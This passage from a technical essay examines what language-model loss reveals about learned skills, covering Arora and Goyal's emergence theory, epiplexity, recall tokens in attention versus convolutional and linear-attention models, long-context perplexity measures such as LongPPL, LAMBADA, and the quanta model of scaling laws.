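But a model that needs few resources may exist even if no efficient training procedure can find it. Sharan and colleagues constructed hidden Markov models that a learner with unlimited computation could learn from relatively few examples. Under a standard kind of assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can predict them well without roughly as much data as the table needs. Their hard cases rely on parity (whether a count is odd or even), so a single corrupted digit flips the answer. Descriptions of the world are usually less sensitive to errors, since a reader who misses a sentence can still follow most stories. Sharan and colleagues suggest that this kind of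 robustness might make prediction easier to learn, but they do not prove it.

The theorem also requires I to be finite, and for natural language it may not be. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg conjectured that the information shared by two adjacent blocks of text grows as a power of their length. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) notes that it grows only as the logarithm of the length for sources described by a fixed number of parameters. If Hilberg's conjecture holds at every length, *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* points out that I is infinite, so I/ε is no longer a usable window length.

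In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) tested the conjecture with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. One of their methods compares the model's loss on the second half of a passage with and without the first half. On Wikipedia and on books published before 1919, the information shared by the two halves grew as a power law over thousands of tokens. Earlier estimates of the exponent ranged from about 0.5, based on Hilberg's samples of at most 100 characters, to 0.95, based on compression programs that probably overestimate it. The *L²M* measurements can't show that the growth continues forever. The growth also doesn't have to come from latent state, since recurring names add to the shared information too.

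Even if the conjecture is true, part of the theorem still holds. The proof uses only the information that the past shares with a block of ℓ tokens. If this grows as ℓ^β, with β below 1, the average error is at most proportional to ℓ^(β−1), which still goes to zero but more slowly. When I is finite, a window ten times as long makes the bound on the error ten times smaller. The same reduction requires a window 100 times as long with β = 0.5, and 100,000 times as long with β = 0.8.

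The theorem's most important limitation is that it bounds an average. A predictor can meet the bound and still get the murderer's name wrong at the end of every detective novel. Sharan and colleagues interpret their theorem as partly a negative result about the loss, because no short segment contains the main message of a story. They suggest scoring a model only at selected tokens, or giving more weight to uncommon ones, but warn that the same kind of proof might apply to those measures.

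### Deriving skills from excess loss

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to show that falling loss must bring new abilities. They first observe that making a model and its training data ten times larger barely changes the total loss, most of which is irreducible, but roughly halves the excess loss. They then connect excess loss to understanding with an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." People know that "they" means the councilmen, so if a model asked who feared violence is evenly split between the two groups, its loss of 0.69 nats is all excess.

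Their theory divides text into pieces between a paragraph and a few pages long. Each piece requires k skills, drawn at random from a very large set, and comes with multiple-choice questions that test whether the model understood it. A model's competence at a skill is the share of the pieces requiring that skill for which it answers correctly. Competence can therefore be partial, whereas the quanta model, another theory of scaling, treats each skill as either present or absent.

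Random mixing keeps the model's errors from concentrating on too many skills. Suppose every piece requires eight skills and the model fails on a tenth of the pieces. By Arora and Goyal's basic theorem, for at least 80 per cent of skills, the model fails on no more than 31 per cent of the pieces that require them. If every piece requires sixteen skills, the 31 per cent limit falls to 24 per cent. These limits hold whichever pieces the model fails on.

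The theory also covers combinations of skills. If the error rate on single pieces of text halves, the error rate on pairs of pieces is at most what it was on single pieces before. Arora and Goyal use this to show that halving the loss gives the model the same guarantee for pairs of skills that it had for single skills. After three tenfold increases in scale, the guarantee covers groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about 10^32 such groups, and a training set of 10^13 tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of them. The model would therefore have to be competent at combinations it had never seen, which would be evidence against the view that it only repeats its training data.

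All of this depends on Arora and Goyal's explicit assumption that a model's average loss on the comprehension questions tracks its excess loss on ordinary text to within a factor of about 1.1. But the dispute is over whether the remaining excess loss reflects failures of understanding. A model could halve its excess loss by learning more surnames and idioms and still fail at every token that requires reasoning.

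Arora and Goyal prove that a question related to the excess loss exists for every token. All possible next words are sorted into two lists, and the model must pick the list that contains the right one. If the excess loss at that token is ε, the model picks the wrong list with a probability of at most √(2ε). At Chinchilla's average excess loss, this bound is 0.56, which is worse than the 0.5 error rate of guessing. More importantly, the question need not test understanding. It can be about spelling or a footballer's birthplace as easily as about who feared violence. There is no proof that performance on questions about understanding tracks the excess loss.

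The assumption that skills mix at random is also an idealisation. Skills that require following a complicated situation may occur together in a few difficult texts, and a model could fail on all of those texts with little effect on its loss. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as news and mathematics, but their theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls in each. They also acknowledge that a model may never learn some skills. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) extends the approach and derives a lower bound on excess loss, but it doesn't test the assumption about the questions because it adopts a similar one.

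### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose measuring how much a model has to learn to reach its loss. Their measure, epiplexity, is short for epistemic complexity. Consider all programs that can assign a probability to a dataset X within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimises

length of the program + average of log2(1/P(X)).

The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy is the second term for P*. Epiplexity therefore measures the structure that a predictor with limited computation can use, while time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable to it. The output of a good random-number generator has almost no epiplexity because no fast program can predict it, even though a short program produced it.

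Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training. Their simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose two training runs start at 10 nats per token and end at 2. If the loss falls in a straight line over a million tokens in one run and over a billion in the other, the area is a thousand times larger in the second, although the final losses are equal. For Chinchilla, the corrected scaling law gives an area of about 61 billion nats, or 11 gigabytes, which is around 2 per cent of the total information in its training text.

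This estimate is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result may not be a bound on anything. It also does not guarantee that the program it describes runs within the time limit. The second estimate trains a student model on text generated by a teacher model and adds up the divergence between the student and the teacher. It gives an explicit program of known length and running time, but takes two to ten times as long to compute. The first estimate is typically several times larger than the second, although the two usually rank datasets similarly.

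In an experiment by Finzi and colleagues, the last reduction in loss required a model to infer hidden facts. They generated sequences using eight different symbols from a table giving the probability that each symbol follows each other symbol. They showed the model part of the table and then a sequence of 512 symbols. To predict well, the model had to use the part it was given and estimate the missing part from the sequence. The program that generated the data never had to estimate anything. The model first learned to read the table and later learned to estimate what was missing, and its final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that does both.

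A harder version shows how much computation such inference can require. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues ran one such rule, rule 30, for four steps, hid some of the starting cells and trained a model to predict the result. The model eventually reached the lowest possible loss, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. With many hidden cells, a model of practical size would have excess loss that looks like randomness.

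Epiplexity can also rise when the loss does. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first raised both the loss and the epiplexity. After further training, the position-first models were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and considerably better at judging which side was ahead. A lower loss on one dataset than on another therefore doesn't show that a model has learned more.

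Later work gives epiplexity mixed support. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) compared 26 programs that generate artificial training data. Models trained on data from programs with higher epiplexity tended to predict Wikipedia text better later (the rank correlation between epiplexity and perplexity was −0.64). The final loss on the artificial data was almost unrelated to later performance. But epiplexity was less useful for choosing between similar programs. In two of three searches, the final program led to better predictions than an earlier program with higher epiplexity. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) introduces estimates that can guide the choice of data during training. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) presents a case in which a related compression score favours one dataset, but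 training on another gives better results on unfamiliar data. Because that score is a stand-in for epiplexity, the case is evidence against using such scores as a general guide, but not against the definition of epiplexity.

Epiplexity measures the amount of structure and not its kind, which is the main difficulty in applying it to the question of world models. A list of birthplaces counts as structure if the facts recur often enough to be worth storing, so Chinchilla's 11 gigabytes could consist largely of the memorised facts that Karpathy describes. More structure can even mean a worse understanding of the source. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict the state of another cellular automaton, rule 54, many steps ahead. Models that had to give the answer directly apparently learned a growing collection of moving patterns and the results of their collisions. With enough computation,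 a model that could write out the intermediate steps did better, probably because it learned the rule itself and applied it repeatedly. Its epiplexity dropped abruptly.

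## Where the loss lies: local patterns, recall and distant context

Average loss and epiplexity are both totals, so they can't be used to identify which predictions a model still gets wrong. Anyone with access to a finished model can find those by examining its predictions one by one. Michaud, Liu and colleagues did this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers. They recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, encyclopedia articles, computer code and other documents.

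### A few costly tokens carry most of the loss

Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had them on a greater share of tokens. These easy tokens contribute little to the average. Most of it comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, depending on the size of the model. A loss of 5 bits means the model gave the right token a probability of 1 in 32, and a loss of 10 bits means 1 in 1,024. One token with a loss of 7 bits adds as much to the total as seventy tokens with losses of 0.1 bits. The losses don't fall into two separate groups, one for tokens the model has learned to predict and one for tokens it has not.

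Many high-loss tokens are probably just unpredictable, rather than ones that require reasoning. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) gives two models' losses on a phrase from Gabriel García Márquez's novel *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. One model could read about 32,000 tokens back and the other about 8,000.

| Token | Loss with long context, nats | Loss with short context, nats |
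|---|---|---|
| inspired | 8.75 | 8.49 |
| by | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| the | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| prints | 7.82 | 8.82 |
| in | 1.32 | 1.03 |
| one | 4.54 | 4.40 |
| of | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mel | 3.76 | 4.84 |
| qu | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| í | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| ades | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| ’ | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| books | 0.26 | 0.46 |

With the long context, "inspired", "prints" and "one" account for 77 per cent of the loss on the phrase. García Márquez could have written many other words in their place, so they would surprise even a reader who followed the story perfectly.

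Reasoning can also matter on tokens with a low loss. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent, and a model that followed the situation would be certain of it. Reasoning could remove only 0.15 bits of loss, so the token would look easy. We can't calculate how much of a token's loss a better model could remove without the token's true probability, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

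### How much a short context explains

Another approach is to try to reproduce a model's predictions using only shortcuts. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a transformer, the standard type of language model, with 160 million parameters. The training data was TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Nguyen then compared the model's predictions with those of 378 rules that use at most the last seven tokens.

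Each rule keeps some of these tokens, ignores others and replaces others with a wildcard that matches any token. It then counts what followed the resulting pattern in the training text. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed those exact words, and another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog". For every prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The table gives the percentage of tokens in 100 stories outside the training data for which the rule's top guess matched the model's.

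| Tokens of context allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all the rules | 30.0 | 44.8 | 54.3 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| Best rule without gaps or wildcards | 30.0 | 44.4 | 52.2 | 57.9 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 65.6 |
| Longest match in the training text | 30.0 | 42.5 | 48.7 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

A slightly different measure of closeness raises the best figure to 79 per cent. On Wikipedia, with a larger model, the best figure is 68 per cent.

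These figures make the rules look more capable than they are, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction. The last row avoids this by always using the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training text, and it matches the model only 57 per cent of the time. Choosing the best length after seeing the prediction adds 9 percentage points, and allowing gaps and wildcards adds another 12. But knowing which earlier words matter may be the difficult part of the prediction. Nguyen acknowledges that the rules describe the model's predictions without explaining them.

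The model and a rule can also agree on a top guess that is wrong. One story read "Roxy loved to climb", but both the model and the best rule predicted "play" instead of "climb". The rule had counted which words followed the sequence of a full stop, any word and "loved to". The model's top guess was right for about 70 per cent of tokens. Agreement on the top guess is a poor guide to loss, since a rule might give a word a probability of 40 per cent where the model gives it 90. The rules also fail to match the model on 22 per cent of tokens, which could easily include the rare ones that require reasoning.

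Nguyen also trained five models that differed only in the order of their training text. When the five made similar predictions, some n-gram rule usually gave nearly the same prediction, even if the context was rare in the training data. He suggests treating predictions that vary between models as noise. So on simple stories, much of what models reliably learn looks like local statistics.

An n-gram model can also use much longer matches. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes one built from a trillion tokens with no limit on n, so it can use the longest matching string of words in its data. Combining it with existing neural language models improved them, so those models were still missing some regularities that a program can find by looking up text. This is evidence against Branwen's premise that shallow gains run out, at least for those models.

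### Recall in attention and gated convolutions

The clearest example of an average loss hiding a single skill comes from comparing two ways of using earlier text. In a transformer, attention compares the current token with every earlier one and takes information from those that match best. This requires a lot of computation for long texts. Gated convolution, an alternative that requires less, combines earlier tokens using weights that depend on their distance and are the same for every text, then multiplies the result by a transformed version of the input.

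In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 attention and gated-convolution models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The best gated-convolution models had a perplexity up to 2.1 points higher than attention models on the Pile. To find the source of the gap, they separated out tokens that a model can predict by associative recall, such as "Rice" after "Tim" in a text that has already mentioned Tim Rice.

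They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the same text and at most 1,250 times in the training data. The second condition excludes common pairs such as "of the", which a model could simply have memorised. Recall tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the text. Their share of the gap between two models is

share = (loss gap on recall tokens × number of recall tokens) / (loss gap on all tokens × number of all tokens).

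The table gives the losses of five models of similar size, in nats.

| Model | Parameters, millions | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens | Share of gap from recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 | 2.40 | 0.77 | 2.52 | |
| Hyena (gated convolution) | 158 | 2.45 | 1.61 | 2.51 | 100% |
| RWKV (gated convolution) | 169 | 2.45 | 1.74 | 2.51 | 100% |
| H3 (gated convolution) | 168 | 2.49 | 1.91 | 2.53 | 88% |
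| Convolution without gating | 128 | 2.83 | 3.24 | 2.80 | 40% |

Hyena's loss on recall tokens is 0.84 nats higher than attention's. Recall tokens are 6.4 per cent of the text, so they add 0.054 nats per token to Hyena's average loss, slightly more than the whole gap of 0.052. Arora and colleagues report this share of the gap as 100 per cent. On other tokens Hyena was no worse than attention. Across the gated convolutions, recall tokens accounted for 82 per cent of the gap on average.

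The models differ more than their average losses suggest. Attention and Hyena are only 0.05 nats apart, but on recall tokens attention gives the right token a geometric mean probability of 46 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for Hyena. An attention model with 70 million parameters also had a lower loss on recall tokens than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion. Recall tokens contribute 2 per cent of the attention model's loss, so a breakdown of that loss would give no reason to single them out.

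Arora and colleagues confirmed the cause by giving a convolutional model an operation that acts only on repeated pairs of tokens, used in fewer than a tenth of its layers. This closed more than 80 per cent of the gap on recall tokens and was enough to beat the attention model on the Pile. Their method counts only exact repetitions, so it misses cases where a model needs to recall something that the text expressed in different words.

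Such hidden skills support the idea that a small difference in loss can matter a great deal. However, the skill here is copying, and a model can complete "Tim Rice" without representing anything about him, even that he is a person.

### When the better average hides the worse memory

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, repeated the analysis with newer models. Linear attention compresses everything a model has read into a memory of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. Lindqvist and Orvieto compared four versions of it with ordinary attention, using models of about 340 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages. Recall tokens made up only 1.7 per cent of this text. They attribute the difference from the earlier 6.4 per cent partly to the kind of text and how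 it is split into tokens.

On recall tokens, the four versions had losses 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than ordinary attention. On all other tokens, the differences ranged from 0.02 nats lower, for the version called Kimi Delta Attention, to 0.04 nats higher. Kimi Delta Attention's average loss over all tokens was nearly 0.02 nats below that of ordinary attention, even though its loss on recall tokens was higher. When the earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back, its loss on recall tokens was 0.33 nats higher.

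The advantage of ordinary attention over the linear versions depends heavily on an exact cue. Lindqvist and Orvieto looked at rare tokens whose first mention was at least 512 tokens back. The linear versions were 0.52 to 0.85 nats worse when the same token came before both mentions, but only 0.02 to 0.20 nats worse when a different token came before the second.

This kind of recall is far from understanding, as questions about a document show. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in a supporting document with a different one to test whether a model would follow the document. The ordinary attention model gave the new answer 16 per cent of the time when asked the original question, and 74 per cent of the time when prompted with the four words that came just before the answer in the document. For Kimi Delta Attention the figures were 14 and 60 per cent. Both models usually needed the preceding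 words to find the answer in the text.

Linear attention was capable of much better recall. On an artificial task, one layer with as much memory as a layer of the language models learned to retrieve 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. Ordinary training on text did not develop this ability, perhaps because recall helps predict so few tokens. For the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore repeated sentences within the text and gave more weight to tokens that benefit from a longer context. Linear attention then matched ordinary attention on long-distance recall but became slightly worse at general language modelling.

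This result is relevant to Branwen's claim that training produces reasoning. Training failed to produce even copying, a much simpler skill, in models that were able to learn it. Tokens that require reasoning may be even rarer than those that require copying. But the ordinary attention model learned to copy from the same text, so rarity alone does not prevent a model from learning a skill.

### What distant text contributes

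Latent state should matter most over long distances, because a fact settled in chapter one can affect a sentence in chapter ten. Some researchers have therefore measured which predictions improve when a model can read further back. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, tested three models with very long context windows on six books from Project Gutenberg. Increasing the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered the loss by 0.09 to 0.11 nats per token. (They call their figures perplexities, but by their formula they are average losses.)

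They also found that each doubling of the context improved the predictions for between 40 and 55 per cent of tokens and worsened them for between 35 and 46 per cent. Hu and colleagues conclude that a large part of the text benefits from distant context, unlike human writing, where they think only a few words depend on something far back. These percentages are weak evidence for that conclusion, because they include tokens that improved by a tiny amount. If the extra text merely disturbed the predictions at random, about half of the tokens would improve. For one of the models, the first doubling improved 53 per cent of tokens and worsened 44 per cent, a difference of only 9 percentage points.

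Longer contexts improved predictions of nouns and adjectives most, and usually helped with the first token of a word more than with the rest of it. Predictions also tended to improve more when the added text repeated the five-token phrase that the predicted token completed, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.53. Hu and colleagues found that longer contexts made the models more confident even when their top guess was wrong, and they suspect that this general rise in confidence contributes to the gains.

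Scheibner and colleagues studied whole distributions of predictions and found two changes of about equal importance as context grew. Predictions became nearly certain for a growing fraction of tokens and slightly less uncertain for the rest. Distant text therefore greatly improves the prediction of a few tokens, with a small benefit for many others. The near-certain predictions are consistent with models copying names and phrases, though Scheibner and colleagues did not test this.

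The phrase from *One Hundred Years of Solitude* shows both effects. Melquíades had not appeared for 10,000 tokens, so his name was missing from the shorter context. The longer context reduced the loss by 1.7 nats on the four tokens of his name, mostly on "Mel" and "qu", and by 1.0 nats on "prints". Recall alone could explain the reduction on the name. The reduction on "prints" is harder to interpret, since the earlier text might have mentioned prints or just made the word more plausible.

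The small gains across many tokens could come from recognizing the text's topic or style. Each extra page gives a model more evidence about what kind of text it is, which slightly improves its guesses everywhere. Topic is a hidden variable, but knowing that a text is about printing does not tell a reader where the printing press now stands. Scheibner and colleagues consider an explanation of this kind and point out a difficulty if it is meant to account for all of the gains. The loss on web text kept falling without a plateau, so the uncertainty left once the topic was known would have to be very small, less than half a bit per character.

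### Scoring only the tokens that depend on context

If distant text matters a lot for only a few tokens, the average loss over all tokens is a poor measure of how well a model uses that text. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, which reads only 4,096 tokens, had about the same perplexity as models with much longer context windows. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports that neither pretraining loss nor loss on long texts predicted how well models handled long-context tasks.

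An arithmetic test in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) shows that average perplexity can be misleading. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a perplexity above 100 on inputs of 16,384 tokens, four times its usual limit. Stretching the model's position encoding lowered this to 15.4, but the perplexity on the digits of the answers was about 16, which is worse than the 10 it would have scored by giving all ten digits the same probability.

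In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found almost no correlation between models' perplexities and their scores on LongBench, a set of tasks that use long documents. They proposed an alternative, LongPPL, which compares the model's predictions of each token given a long context and given a short one. It then calculates perplexity only over the tokens for which the distant text makes a large difference.

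*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) reports that LongPPL correlates well with performance on many long-context tasks. In its experiments with further training on long documents, LongPPL also improved much faster than perplexity on tokens that depend little on distant text. The paper cautions that comparing the two rates does not show how much each cause contributed to the total gain.

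Helm and colleagues used a similar comparison in training, giving more weight to tokens for which the long-context and short-context predictions differed. Compared with equal weights, one version of this method raised the LongBench score of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 44.4 to 46.5, but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.4 to 60.2. Improving a model's use of distant text can therefore weaken its other abilities.

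On shorter texts, plain perplexity can be a useful guide. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained copies of Google's Gemma 3 on school mathematics problems, each copy with solutions in one of 14 styles, from bare answers to long explanations with checks. Copies trained on styles that had a lower perplexity before training tended to solve problems better afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

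In the same test, a small rise in perplexity still accompanied a large drop in accuracy. Short explanations had a perplexity of 2.73, and models trained on them reached 33 per cent accuracy over six sets of problems. When Prasad and colleagues inserted eight irrelevant steps into each explanation, perplexity rose only to 2.86, but accuracy fell to 12 per cent.

Scoring only the tokens that depend on distant text, as LongPPL does, doesn't separate recall from reasoning either. A model needs distant text both to recall a name last mentioned 10,000 tokens ago and to work out a murderer's identity from clues.

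### Words that people can predict only from the whole passage

People can help identify tokens that are hard to predict from the nearest words alone. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) collected passages from stories and asked people to guess the last word of each. They kept only the passages whose last word people could guess after reading the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. No language model they tested got more than 1 per cent of these words right. The dataset is now a routine test, and Lindqvist and Orvieto use it for models with 340 million parameters.

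The two conditions reject "of" in "one of", because the sentence alone is enough to predict it, and "inspired" in the passage about Melquíades, because even the whole passage is not enough. Paperno and colleagues had to search for words that meet both conditions, which suggests that such words are uncommon. But they chose passages for a test rather than sampling text at random, so their dataset cannot show what fraction of ordinary tokens meet the conditions, or how much of the loss falls on them.

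LAMBADA's conditions also don't guarantee that predicting a word requires a world model. If the last word of a passage is the name of a character mentioned in the first sentence, people will guess it with the earlier sentences and fail without them. A model could guess it by copying the name. LAMBADA is a better guide than loss alone to where broad context is useful, but it doesn't show how a model uses that context.

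### Whether the right words cause the difference

*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether differences in perplexity fall on the words that should cause them. It used pairs of sentences that differ in only one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Each prompt contained both sentences and labelled them, for example by calling one ambiguous and the other unambiguous. The incorrect version of the prompt swapped the two sentences.

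A model passed if its perplexity was lower on the correct prompt. Prins and colleagues then matched the tokens of the two prompts and calculated how much of the difference in perplexity came from the words that distinguish the sentences. They first checked the method on nonsense strings containing a single real word, and most of the difference fell on that word.

On real sentences, the distinguishing words had more influence than other words but rarely explained the whole difference. In the four models tested, which had roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, they explained at most half of it on two grammatical tasks. They explained more, and sometimes all, on pairs that tested ambiguity. The share they explained was not reliably high in models with high accuracy. For some pairs, part of the difference came from the full stop at the end of the sentence.

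Prins and colleagues conclude that the models partly rely on cues other than the expected ones. That may be right, but even an ideal predictor would assign different probabilities to more than the distinguishing words, because changing one word changes the true probabilities of the words after it and the chance that the sentence ends there. One of their measures also sums absolute differences, so small fluctuations on many tokens add up instead of canceling. The test still shows that a model can prefer the right sentence for reasons that have little to do with the word that makes it right.

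### The share that nobody has measured

No study has yet labelled the tokens in a sample of ordinary text by whether predicting them well requires reasoning about the situation. It is therefore unknown whether such tokens account for most of the excess loss or a small fraction of it.

A program can check whether a pair of words has occurred before or whether a prediction changes with more context, but it cannot easily check whether a reader would have to reason to predict a word, so people would probably have to label the examples. If one token in 1,000 required reasoning, they would have to read 100,000 tokens to find about 100 examples. They would also disagree about many cases, because the same word can often be predicted without reasoning, as with the librarian who likes to encourage reading.

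With labels alone, we could measure only the total loss on these tokens, including the part that no predictor could remove. Helm and colleagues, for example, class a token as inherently hard if both the long-context and the short-context model are unsure of it, and they give it little weight in training. This class includes words that the writer chose freely, but it would also include any word that both models could have predicted with better reasoning.

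If a stronger model has a lower average loss on the labelled tokens than a weaker one, the weaker model's excess loss on them is at least the difference. However, that difference might come from stored facts or better recall. To attribute it to reasoning, researchers would need examples in which the names, facts and wording helped neither model.

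## Two theories of what each further drop in loss consists of

Without a labelled sample, the shape of the loss curve is the next best evidence. Loss falls as a power of model size and of data size, and a theory that explains this power law also implies something about what a model learns with each further drop. One theory implies that the model learns ever rarer skills, and another that it learns to use ever more distant text.

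### Ever rarer skills

Michaud and colleagues assume that what a model can learn from text comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum can be a stored fact, an algorithm or any other basic skill, and a model either has it or lacks it. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the k-th most useful one helps with a share of tokens equal to

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1).

Here α is a positive number, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to one. In the simplest version each token depends on exactly one quantum. The average loss on such a token is b if the model lacks the quantum and a if it has it. A model with the first n quanta therefore has a loss of

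L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_n+1 + p_n+2 + …).

The irreducible loss is a, and the rest is excess loss. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

excess loss ≈ (b − a) × n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1)),

which is a power law in the number of quanta learned. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model, and α is also the exponent with which loss falls as models grow. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 on the six smaller Pythia models they tested (the seventh did not fit the curve). The table shows what the formula gives for that value.

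| Rank of the quantum | Text calls for it once in | Excess loss left after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 tokens | 92% |
| 1,000 | 22,000 tokens | 54% |
| 1 million | 40 million tokens | 30% |
| 1 billion | 70 billion tokens | 17% |

The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens. By this formula, only about 4 billion quanta are common enough that we would expect them to appear at least once in that much text, and a model that learned all of them would still have 15 per cent of its excess loss.

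These figures are very sensitive to the exponent. Michaud and colleagues appear to have fitted the total loss without a term for irreducible loss, and subtracting irreducible loss makes the curve steeper. In the refit of Pythia described earlier, including that term changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

| Exponent | Quanta needed to cut excess loss by a tenth | Quanta needed to halve it |
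|---|---|---|
| 0.083, as measured on Pythia | 3.6 times as many | 4,200 times as many |
| 0.166, twice that | 1.9 times | 65 times |
| 0.348, from the corrected Chinchilla fit | 1.4 times | 7.3 times |

The quanta model also predicts how loss falls with data. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, the excess loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent α/(α+1), where α is the model-size exponent. The data exponent should therefore always be smaller than α. The constants printed for Chinchilla agree with this fairly well, since a model-size exponent of 0.34 predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and Hoffmann and colleagues printed 0.28. The corrected constants disagree with the prediction, because the data exponent should be 0.26 but the refit gives 0.37, which is larger than the model-size exponent. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats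 size and data as separate limits, whereas in practice larger networks also learn more from the same data.

### Sudden learning under a smooth average

Michaud and colleagues trained small neural networks on an artificial task to show that the mechanism can work. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is on, and its position indicates which of 500 subtasks to do. Each subtask is to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of the remaining 100 is odd or even. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help, so a network gains little from learning half of a subtask. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law with α = 0.4. The most common subtask makes up about 35 per cent of the examples, and the rarest about one in 17,000.

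On each subtask the loss stayed flat at first and then dropped. The drops came at different times, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks, and the average over all subtasks fell smoothly, close to the predicted power law. Michaud and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the amount of data or the width of the network. The network learned each subtask only above a certain scale, and the average again fell smoothly. The average loss can therefore fall smoothly even when the network learns each subtask suddenly. *Loss in the Crowd* proposes that hidden breakthroughs like these also occur throughout the training of ordinary networks, and describes a method that recovered them on synthetic arithmetic.

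However, the artificial data had separate skills and a power law built in. When Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens in real text across the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most fell at several sizes. They explain this by supposing that most tokens depend on several quanta. That makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can add up to any smooth curve. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

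Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Liu proposes such a process in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*. In this account, a language model represents many more features than its layers have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and this interference adds a loss inversely proportional to the model's width. If Liu is right, some of a larger model's lower loss may come from representing the same features more precisely, without any new skill.

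Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and with confidence, and grouped them by which changes to the model's parameters would improve each prediction. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank to the power −1.24, where the theory predicts −1.083, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in their estimate at 0.2 or more. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows α to be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.44, so halving the excess loss could require anywhere from five times to 30 million times as many quanta. The smallest model also already predicted these tokens well, so they are weak evidence about what larger models learn last.

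### Frequency and depth

In the quanta model, a language model learns skills in order of how much they lower the average loss, regardless of their depth. It would learn to recall a footballer's birthplace and to infer who has the key to the cellar equally late if both were needed equally rarely and lowered the loss by the same amount each time.

The theory even gives some reason to expect models to learn general skills early. The rule for addition, for example, helps with every sum, so it is useful far more often than the answer to any one sum and comes earlier in the order. Suppose following a situation were a similarly general skill and helped with one token in 1,000, the invented figure used earlier. With the Pythia exponent, it would be roughly the 57th quantum learned, and a model that had just learned it would still have about two thirds of its excess loss. The last tenths of a nat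 would then consist of other quanta, mostly narrower ones.

Reasoning could make up the last tenths only if it consisted of a very large number of separate, rare skills. This is possible, since a neural network may need largely different skills to follow a chess game, a bankruptcy and a dinner party. Some skills also depend on others and would be learned later. A model can't work out who has the key, for example, until it can tell the characters apart. Michaud and colleagues suggest that quanta may form such a hierarchy, but their derivation treats them as independent. Whether reasoning makes up the last tenths therefore depends mainly on how general its skills are, and the loss curve can't be used to tell because it has the same shape either way.

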